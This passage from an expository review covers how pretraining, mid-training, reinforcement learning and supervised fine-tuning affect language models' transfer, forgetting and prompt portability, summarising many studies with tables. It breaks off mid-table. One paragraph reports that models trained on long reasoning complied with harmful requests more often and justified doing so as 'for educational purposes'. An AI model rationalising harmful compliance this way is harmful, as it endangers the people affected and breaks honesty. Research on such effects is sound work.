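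When a model gave a city the label for the wrong continent, such as Asia for Munich, the probe had often ranked that continent highly too, even when the original model could name the right one. Some false answers may therefore come from the same process that lets a model generalise correctly, applied to knowledge that it stores in a less usable form. These results are correlations, so they do not show that making facts easier for a probe to read would prevent the errors.

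### Exposure to skills before reinforcement learning

Experiments on public models cannot easily show how earlier training affects reinforcement learning, because few developers disclose all their pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training 100M-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. They set each problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it required. For example, if one zoo has 6 lions and 2 elephants and another has twice as many animals, finding the second zoo's total takes two operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every required step was right, which ruled out most lucky guesses.

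They first pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied GRPO. On problems in this range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, the pattern expected from sharpening. On longer problems, the effect depended on how many operations the training problems had. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 even on tests with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations gave the model too few successes to learn much.

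Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of harder problems, those with about 8 to 10 operations, in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning helped most when these made up 20% of the data, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. At 50%, the model did better both before and after reinforcement learning but gained less from it. With very few hard problems, the model had learned less that reinforcement learning could improve. The lowest share was 0.1%, so the experiment did not test a model with no exposure to them.

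A second experiment included that case. In pretraining, the models learned to solve problems of every length about zoos but saw at most the simplest ones about schools. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve long ones. At 1%, it learned to solve them even at 20 operations. Since 0.1% is still roughly 10 million tokens, the model needed more than brief exposure to the new setting.

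These results help reconcile the findings on sharpening with those on new combinations of skills. Reinforcement learning could teach the models to reason through many steps in a setting where they had seen only single steps, but it could not make up for a lack of knowledge about the setting. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to large models, whose training data is far more varied.

Mid-training can supply the missing exposure. To compare it fairly with reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues expressed the cost of both in tokens:

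```
T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L
```

N is the number of problems, r is the number of answers sampled per problem, and L is the maximum length of a problem and its answer. With 6 answers per problem and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, 100 steps of 1,024 problems each take as much compute as mid-training on about 2.1 billion tokens.

With equal compute, the best pass@1 came from mostly mid-training and a little reinforcement learning on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, and from a short mid-training stage followed by much more reinforcement learning on the hardest problems. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training was therefore most useful when compute was limited or when a model had to be right on its first attempt.

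### Mid-training in biology, tool use and software

Studies of larger models generally find that mid-training helps, but it is less clear whether it makes reinforcement learning itself more effective. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 models to models of DNA and RNA. Continued pretraining on general biology text improved later results in almost every comparison. They write that the benefit was largest after reinforcement learning. But in the one case for which they give numbers, the 1.7B model on unfamiliar DNA problems, it improved the effect of SFT by 0.2 and that of reinforcement learning by only 0.08.

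The evidence is stronger for tool use, where a model has to choose a program, supply the right inputs and act on the result. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MidTool*, trained Qwen3 base models on 20.3 billion tokens of technical documents, code and examples of tool use. They then applied the same SFT and reinforcement learning to models with and without this stage. BFCL tests whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-Bench tests customer service tasks, and MCP-Universe tests work with real online tools. The table gives final scores in percent and the gain from reinforcement learning in points:

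| Model and test | Final score without mid-training | Final score with mid-training | Gain from RL without mid-training | Gain from RL with mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BFCL | 39.5 | 54.2 | −0.2 | +3.9 |
| 4B, τ²-Bench | 13.0 | 20.0 | +4.5 | +7.7 |
| 4B, MCP-Universe | 2.2 | 10.1 | +0.6 | +5.0 |
| 8B, BFCL | 45.8 | 55.1 | −1.8 | +4.0 |
| 8B, τ²-Bench | 17.6 | 21.3 | +7.2 | +6.6 |
| 8B, MCP-Universe | 5.0 | 9.5 | +1.7 | +5.6 |

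Reinforcement learning added more after mid-training in five of the six comparisons. But mid-training did not help with the web search tasks in MCP-Universe, which require a long search for evidence, and none of the models scored any points on them.

Much of the improvement came from text written by stronger models, including a 235B Qwen3 model and several versions of GPT-5. When Jiang and colleagues mid-trained the 4B model only on the filtered documents and code, its BFCL score after SFT rose by 2.6 points, compared with 10.5 for the full mixture. Its τ²-Bench score fell slightly. Mid-training of this kind is therefore partly distillation, even though it uses the pretraining objective.

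Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) saw the same pattern in software engineering. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, they mid-trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30B model that uses 3B of its weights for each token. Most of the text was code repositories and records of changes to them, and about 10% was records of AI agents at work. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training, followed by SFT, the model solved 64.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 60.7% for a model given the same SFT without mid-training. Its pass@3 also rose, from 72.2% to 75.0%, so both coverage and reliability improved.

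The agent records accounted for most of this kind of gain. In an earlier run with 100 billion tokens, the full mixture raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 3.8 points, but the same mixture without agent records raised it by only 0.8. Training the model to predict tool output as well as the agent's own actions lowered the score after SFT by about 10 points.

The other material did teach the model specific skills. In one test, a model reads the history of changes to a file and writes out the final version. After training on 10 billion tokens, half of them from such changes, the base model reproduced 29.8% of the files exactly, compared with 1.3% without that material. However, Singhal and colleagues found that scores on tests like this did not reliably predict a model's performance after SFT.

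The researchers also checked whether the advantage from mid-training would survive reinforcement learning. The mid-trained model led by 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified after SFT and by 2.6 after 20 steps of GRPO, though neither model improved during those steps. The researchers say the run was too short to measure a gain from reinforcement learning, and they ran it only once. The early steps did not erase the lead, but this does not show that mid-training made reinforcement learning more effective. They also did not test whether the same number of tokens would have helped as much in ordinary pretraining or SFT.

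### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

More pretraining may sometimes make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% lower on several standard tests. The 3-trillion-token version did no better than one trained on half as many tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect *catastrophic overtraining*.

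Longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, and one explanation is that the model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights. Researchers tested this in models of 15M to 90M weights by adding the same amount of random noise to the weights after different amounts of pretraining. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more training helps. Later, the sensitivity can grow faster, and the fine-tuned model gets worse. Smaller fine-tuning updates delay this point but also limit what the model can learn.

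It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in OLMo-7B, which was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In OLMo-1B it appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight, whereas the 7B model was trained on only about 430 per weight. If this ratio determines when the problem begins, a 7B model would reach that point at about 17.5 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15 trillion used for Llama-3-8B. The OLMo-1B versions they compared were also saved from a single training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the versions differed in learning rate as well as number of tokens. The experiments that removed this difference used only the very small models.

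The post-cutoff training by Öncel and colleagues offers some further evidence. OLMo2-7B, which had the fewest original training tokens per weight, gained most on recent events, and Llama-3.2-1B, which had the most, lost slightly. But Llama-3.1-8B gained less than its tokens per weight would suggest, and the rank correlation of −0.63 between tokens per weight and gain across six models could easily be due to chance. The model families also differ in their data and design. Even the heavily trained models lost little general ability, so any extra sensitivity did little damage at the learning rates that worked best.

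The learning rate matters in larger models too. When Singhal and colleagues mid-trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for 100 billion tokens, its score on MATH-500 fell from 79.7% to 78.8% at a low learning rate, but to 61.7% at a rate five times as high. But in their early runs, the low rate had also produced smaller gains after SFT. Springer and colleagues describe the same trade-off, although testing a single starting model cannot show whether longer pretraining made it worse.

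## What does training on one task do to a model's other abilities?

Training a model for one purpose can damage its other abilities, which researchers call *forgetting*. For example, mid-training Nemotron for software engineering at a high learning rate made it worse at mathematics. Training can also improve a model's performance on tasks outside the training data, which is called *transfer*. Researchers measure both effects by testing a model on such tasks before and after training, and a single experiment often finds some of each.

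### New rules and new subjects

Much of the debate began with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on tasks with one set of rules and tested it with another. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that made 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with relative ones such as "slightly left".

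Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 11.5% to 15.0% in the card game and from 80.8% to 91.8% in navigation, while SFT lowered it to 3.4% and 1.3% respectively. The pattern was the same in versions of the tasks with images. However, reinforcement learning worked only after an initial round of SFT had stabilised the format of the model's output.

The model probably scored only 1.3% because it was still answering in compass directions, a learned habit that the new instructions in the prompt did not override. Poor navigation alone would not explain such a low score, since choosing at random among the few permitted moves would give a much higher one.

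A change of subject is a harder test than a change of rules. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. One copy imitated correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, and another went through GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind, in percent:

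| Tests | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Answer format probably explains part of both the gains and the losses. The base model scored only 10.7% on the planning test, ACPBench, but *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.3% for the same model. Without that test, the average for other reasoning rises from 36.6% to only 37.5% after SFT, and to 46.2% after reinforcement learning. In HaluEval, one of the tests in the last row, the model judges whether an answer contains false information. Random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time, yet the SFT model scored 2.3%, probably because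 it failed to give a readable yes or no to most questions.

Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in more than 20 public models, but those models also differ in size and training data.

### When supervised fine-tuning transfers

Short training can make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 correct mathematical solutions with long reasoning. After one pass over the data, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, much as in the 2025 study. When the researchers trained for eight passes, scores on coding, science and instruction following fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the base model.

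Answer length moved in the opposite direction. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and kept exploring unproductive paths. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more checking. The model seems to have imitated the form of long reasoning before it learned to use such reasoning.

When the number of training steps was fixed, repeating a small set of examples helped more than training once on a larger set. A model trained for eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000 examples. These gains may not carry over to later reinforcement learning, as in the experiments on repeating SFT data described earlier.

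The content of the solutions also mattered. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes over different data, in percent:

| Training data | AIME24 | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
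| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The solutions involve trial, error and checking but very little mathematical knowledge. Training on them nearly tripled the AIME24 score, so the model must have learned, or learned to use more often, a way of working that applies to other problems. It could use this approach on AIME24 because it already knew the mathematics. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker base model, gained less than a point on each of the two mathematics tests from the same data. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the mathematical solutions, the 14B model improved broadly, while the 1.7B model improved little or got worse on every test.

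Models that improved at reasoning also became less safe. All three models tested complied with harmful requests more often after training on long reasoning. The increase was much smaller after training on the same solutions without the reasoning. The models often justified answering, for example by writing that the information was "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues found such justifications in 67% of one model's responses to harmful requests, compared with 6% before training.

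They also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems, using the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. This contradicts the idea that SFT can only memorise, but it doesn't establish that SFT is the better method, because the SFT model learned from a stronger teacher and the two runs used different amounts of computation.

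### The same mathematics in two models

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting, and its effects depend on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, using 48,000 mathematics problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues had assembled. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 problems with 16 answers to each. The table shows some of the scores before and after training, in percent:

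| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Competitive programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Questions in a conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
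| Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

One model's score rose and the other's fell on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, although some of the changes were smaller than a point. Both models got worse on four tests, which covered instruction following, detecting false statements and safety.

The models differed in prior training as well as family. Gemma had already gone through instruction tuning, while Qwen was a base model and had more to gain from learning how to present an answer. Gemma also improved by only 2 points on MATH-500, so the training had less effect on it even in mathematics.

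Individual answers show two kinds of loss. On one tool-use task, the trained Qwen model made the correct call but failed to stop there. It asked for the tool's output and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. The other loss was in judgement. The model accepted a false statement about which of two magazines was older, though the background text gave the date it needed and the base model had rejected the statement.

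Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its competitive programming score further, to 30.2%, and its planning score to 72.1%. Its scores on tool use and instruction following fell slightly more than they had with mathematics alone.

Even the direction of a change can vary between similar experiments. Huan and colleagues had also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO. In their study, the model's score for following instructions rose by 0.8 points and its HaluEval score rose by 5.0. In the later study, those scores fell by 6.6 and 6.7 points respectively. Changes of this size in a single training run are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

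SFT caused wider losses in the same study. Qwen got worse on 10 of the 14 tests and Gemma on all of them. The training solutions came from another Qwen model, which may explain why Gemma got worse on more tests. But both SFT models scored 0.0% on two tests, which suggests that their answers were in the wrong format. They were also trained for only one and a half passes through the data, so they may still have been in the early dip that Ren and colleagues observed.

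### Coverage and the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues also measured coverage, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. These are the results before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, in percent:

| Test | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
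| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Coverage fell in five of the six comparisons on mathematics, but the evidence for a real loss is weak. Each change on AIME is only one or two problems out of 30, and random guessing would solve about 64% of AIME problems given 1,024 attempts at each. Of the two AIME 2024 problems that Qwen no longer solved after training, the base model had solved one only three times and the other only once.

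The increase on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets, is more convincing because BoxNet has 100 problems and a correct plan is much harder to guess than a number. Gemma's coverage almost doubled even though its average accuracy fell, because it solved 14 new puzzles but became less reliable on the 16 it could already solve. On one puzzle, it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749.

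To explain how mathematics training could have such different effects, the researchers had a language model sort answers to 240 questions by method, using 16 answers per question from the Qwen base model and 16 from its trained version. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that the base model never used in its answers to the same question. On one coding problem, for example, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster binary search.

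The base model may already have used such a method occasionally. If it used the method in 5% of its attempts, there would be a 44% chance of not seeing it in 16 samples.

Cheng and colleagues describe answering as two steps, in which a model chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Under their assumptions, training changes the choice on a new task as follows:

```
P_after(s | new task)  ∝  P_before(s | new task) · [ P_after(s | training) / P_before(s | training) ]^c
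```

Here s is a strategy, and c measures how much the model's internal representation of the new task overlaps with that of the training task. The formula above is for one training task. When there are several, it multiplies their effects.

Suppose a model can either derive an answer or search through cases. It uses each strategy half the time in training, and reinforcement learning changes the shares to 95% and 5%. With a c of 1, this multiplies the weight of deriving by 1.9 and that of searching by 0.1 on the new task. If only searching works there, and the model previously searched 40% of the time, its new probability of searching is

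```
0.4 · 0.1 / (0.4 · 0.1 + 0.6 · 1.9) ≈ 0.034
```

The model's success rate falls from 40% to 3.4%, although it searches as well as before. With a c of 0.5, the rate falls only to 13%.

The same training can help on a different task. If only deriving works on that task, and the model tried it in 1 of 1,000 attempts before training, the training raises its success rate from 0.1% to 1.9% and its pass@64 from 6% to 70%. Reweighting existing strategies can therefore widen or narrow coverage.

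The model also explains why SFT might forget more. Reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that produces correct answers in training, while SFT strengthens only those in the teacher's solutions. If a new task needs a strategy that works in training but isn't in the teacher's solutions, SFT is more likely than reinforcement learning to have suppressed it.

However, the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot test whether training creates new ones. It shows that a rise in coverage like the one on BoxNet can happen without a new strategy, but it does not rule out that one appeared.

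### Why reinforcement learning usually forgets less

A task often has many correct answers, and some require less change to the model than others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. They tested this with a small network that had to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit.

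Suppose the network is given a 4 and initially answers "4" with a probability of 45%, "8" with 15% and "9" with 40%. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answer, "9", and keep the ratio between the two right ones, so that "4" has a probability of 75% and "8" has 25%. SFT with "8" as the label for every even digit would raise the probability of "8" to 100%. Both networks would be fully accurate, but the KL divergence from the initial distribution is 0.51 in the first case and 1.90 in the second.

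In this experiment, the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. That figure comes from averaging over the starting model's answers; the usual version, which averages over the trained model's answers, explained 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting less well, explaining only 34% to 58% of the variation.

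Shenfeld and colleagues then chose the SFT labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the training objective itself is not the cause of forgetting. However, finding such labels requires knowing all the correct answers and their probabilities, which is rarely possible for language.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with many settings. When performance on the new task was equal, reinforcement learning preserved older abilities better. A curve based on KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

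Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models of 1B to 8B. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, in points:

| Model and trained task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
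| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, so the researchers removed its features one at a time. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler form of reinforcement learning, without GRPO's comparison within a group, learned less but also forgot little. This left on-policy data as the explanation for GRPO's lower forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion. In their experiments, training only on the model's own correct answers worked much like GRPO, while training on right and wrong answers from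 outside sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

Reinforcement learning can preserve a model's old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contrary to a common expectation. In theory, SFT should spread probability over many kinds of answer, whereas reinforcement learning should concentrate it on a few and abandon the rest. Chen and colleagues reproduced that pattern in a simulation where the model was a single bell curve. When they used two curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, the result reversed. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve and left the first almost untouched, while SFT drew probability away from the first. A language model with many separate skills is arguably more like the second case. But reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new target was far from both curves.

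KL divergence was a weaker predictor in their experiments. Across models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, so it explained about 27% of the variation in a linear fit. For Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 with no average loss on other tasks, while SFT on instructions produced a divergence of 61.1 and an average loss of 26.2 points. Combining tasks with answers of different lengths may hide a closer relationship within each task. But even on the general-knowledge task alone, the SFT version of Llama-3.2-1B with the smaller divergence lost more. A small divergence is therefore a useful sign that a model has kept its abilities, but we can't tell from a large one how much the model has lost.

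The style of correct answers might be enough to cause forgetting. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, proved this for a simple classifier that chooses the phrase with the highest score. Suppose that "no" and "wrong" both score 1.2 on an old question, "yes" and "correct" both score 1.0, and the right answer is negative. The new training examples use "yes" for every positive answer but use both negative phrases equally. If training on them raises the score of "yes" by 0.5 and lowers that of "correct" by 0.5, "yes" has the highest score on the old question, at 1.5. The classifier then gets that question wrong, although every new example was right. Reinforcement learning that rewards both phrases equally doesn't have this effect in this model. The proof needs several special conditions, so it identifies a possible cause of forgetting in language models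 but doesn't measure how important it is.

### Reducing forgetting and what it costs

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to reduce forgetting. It did so during SFT in experiments by Chen and colleagues, but the model also learned less of the new task, even with five times as many passes over the data.

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can also reduce forgetting, but the answers must be resampled as the model changes. When the researchers sampled answers once from the starting model and trained it on the correct ones, this still caused severe forgetting. Sampling new answers before each training pass removed most or all of the forgetting while matching the accuracy of ordinary SFT. This takes less sampling than reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step, but it still requires a way to check whether the answers are correct.

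Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, avoid the check. They run ordinary SFT once, save ten versions of the model along the way, and have each version answer the training questions. They then go back to the original model and train it on a mixture of these answers and the teacher's solutions. The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in percent, include two tests of retained ability, HotpotQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions:

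| Method | MATH-500, a trained task | ARC-Challenge | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 80.5 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 76.4 | 42.7 | 24.1 |
| SFT on answers from the original model | 74.2 | 51.8 | 33.1 |
| SFT on the mixture | 77.8 | 79.2 | 51.7 |
| GRPO | 77.4 | 80.2 | 53.1 |

The mixture uses no rewards, yet it kept nearly as much of the model's other abilities as GRPO did. But it requires two training runs and ten sampled answers per question, some of which may be wrong.

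Developers can also *replay* old data by mixing it with the new, as OpenAI did to reduce InstructGPT's alignment tax. Replay adds computation to every training run. If half of each batch is old data, a developer must train on twice as many tokens to cover the same new material. Replay also requires suitable old data, which the model's maker may not have released.

LoRA adapters restrict how training can change a model's weights. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues compared them with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, models trained with adapters generally learned less of the new task but kept more of their other abilities. Higher ranks can narrow the gap in learning, as they did in the training on recent web pages. But a small adapter can change a model's output a great deal, and in the preference training of OpenLLaMA-3B,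 averaging the old and new weights worked better than LoRA. An adapter's clearest advantage is that removing it restores the original model, though the new skill is lost.

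## How long do the gains last?

Most of the experiments described so far tested a model right after its prompt was chosen or its training ended. But users often move a prompt to a different model, and developers often train a model again for another purpose, either of which can remove the gain.

### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt improves a model only while the text stays in the context. A user can keep the text and give it to another model, but the results vary widely. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, used GEPA and five other methods to optimise prompts for eight models. The models had to solve chess puzzles, choosing each move from a list of legal ones. The researchers then took the best prompt found for each of seven models and gave it unchanged to the others. (For the eighth,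 GPT-5.6 Luna, the best prompt was still the original one.)

Of the 49 combinations, 31 improved accuracy, 16 reduced it and two left it the same. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a model that selects a move without writing any text, improved the accuracy of all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best method applied to DeepSeek itself averaged 16.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own optimisation, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%, but its prompt made five of the other seven models less accurate. Part of the difference may be because Flash Lite's best prompts consisted mostly of example puzzles, while Jev's relied more on written advice about chess.

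Optimising prompts for puzzles did not clearly improve play either. In short games against the chess program Stockfish, the three models tested made slightly smaller mistakes on average with their optimised prompts, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Other studies also disagree about how well prompts transfer. When Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3-8B and gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini, its average score on six tasks rose by 9.0 points. Three other methods gained only 3.3 to 6.1 points, even though they optimised prompts directly for GPT-4.1 Mini. But about half of the 9.0-point gain came from one task, HotpotQA, where the score rose by 27.7 points.

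*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) looked at four optimised prompts that had improved a model's results on the group of questions it originally handled worst. None of the gains held on Qwen3-235B, and all four became losses on GPT-4o mini. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a prompt optimised with GEPA raised DeepSeek-V3.2's algebra score from 91.7% to 100%, but hand-written prompts worked better for GLM 5 on algebra and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both tests. Judging by the scores, each test had only about 36 questions, so DeepSeek's gain was probably three questions.

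Prompts may transfer poorly partly because models respond differently to the same wording. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt. For a typical pair of models, the effects of these removals on one model explained 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. When the researchers removed single words instead, the figure fell to 17%. They did not test optimised prompts, but a search that adjusts the wording for one model could easily exploit responses that another model does not share.

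### Distilling a prompt into the weights

*Context distillation* trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present, so that users can leave the prompt out. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the prompt. Another copy, the student, learns to give similar answers without it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use the student's own answers for this:

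1. The student writes an answer to a question without seeing the prompt.
2. The teacher receives the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and calculates the probability of every possible next token at each position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The process repeats with new questions, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

The training minimises

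```
average over t of  KL( π_student(· | x, y_<t)  ‖  π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) )
```

where c is the prompt, x is the question and y is the student's answer. In the older, off-policy version, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to reproduce them. The table compares the methods, in percent. For medicine, the prompt was a set of optimised instructions. For mathematics and Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, it was a list of lessons that the model had written after earlier attempts.

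| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, medicine | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, medicine | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |

The distilled models did better than the original models with the prompt, but they had also trained on many more questions of the same kind, so the result does not show that weights store a prompt better than the context does. For mathematics and the game, Ye and colleagues also reported the saved version with the highest test accuracy, which makes the distilled models look somewhat better than they are.

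On-policy distillation also preserved other abilities better, in line with the earlier findings on forgetting. After on-policy distillation on Frozen Lake, the model scored 67.1% on following instructions, compared with 67.3% originally and 65.1% after off-policy distillation.

Distillation can also help when a prompt does not transfer directly to another model. When Ye and colleagues put lessons written by Qwen3-8B into the prompts of smaller Qwen3 models, accuracy fell. Accuracy rose when Qwen3-8B kept the lessons in its own prompt and was distilled into the smaller models. Some of this gain probably came from having a stronger teacher.

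A distilled model may get worse if a user puts the original prompt back. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found this in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. A distilled Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Of the questions it answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong with it. This likely happens because the training only controls how the model answers without the prompt.

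Wang and colleagues added a training term that keeps the student's answers with the prompt close to its answers without the prompt. The prompt then overturned a smaller share of correct answers in 12 of the 14 cases, and for the Llama model the share fell to 1.6%. But the same term can remove a benefit of using the prompt when the student has not fully absorbed it. In one version of Frozen Lake, the win rate with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1%. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

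### Turning a document into an adapter

Training separately on every prompt or document is slow, so Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to replace that training with a single step. The target model, Gemma-2-2B, first reads the document. The second network then converts the activations from each layer into a LoRA adapter, which lets the target model answer questions about the document without having it in the context. For long documents, the network makes an adapter for each section and combines them.

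Producing the adapter takes less than a second, but some information is lost. On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, the model reached 82.5% of the score it achieved with the passage in its prompt. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. These are the results on 2WikiMultihopQA, which uses longer documents:

| Method | Share of the score with the document in the prompt | Time per document |
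|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | about 85% | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
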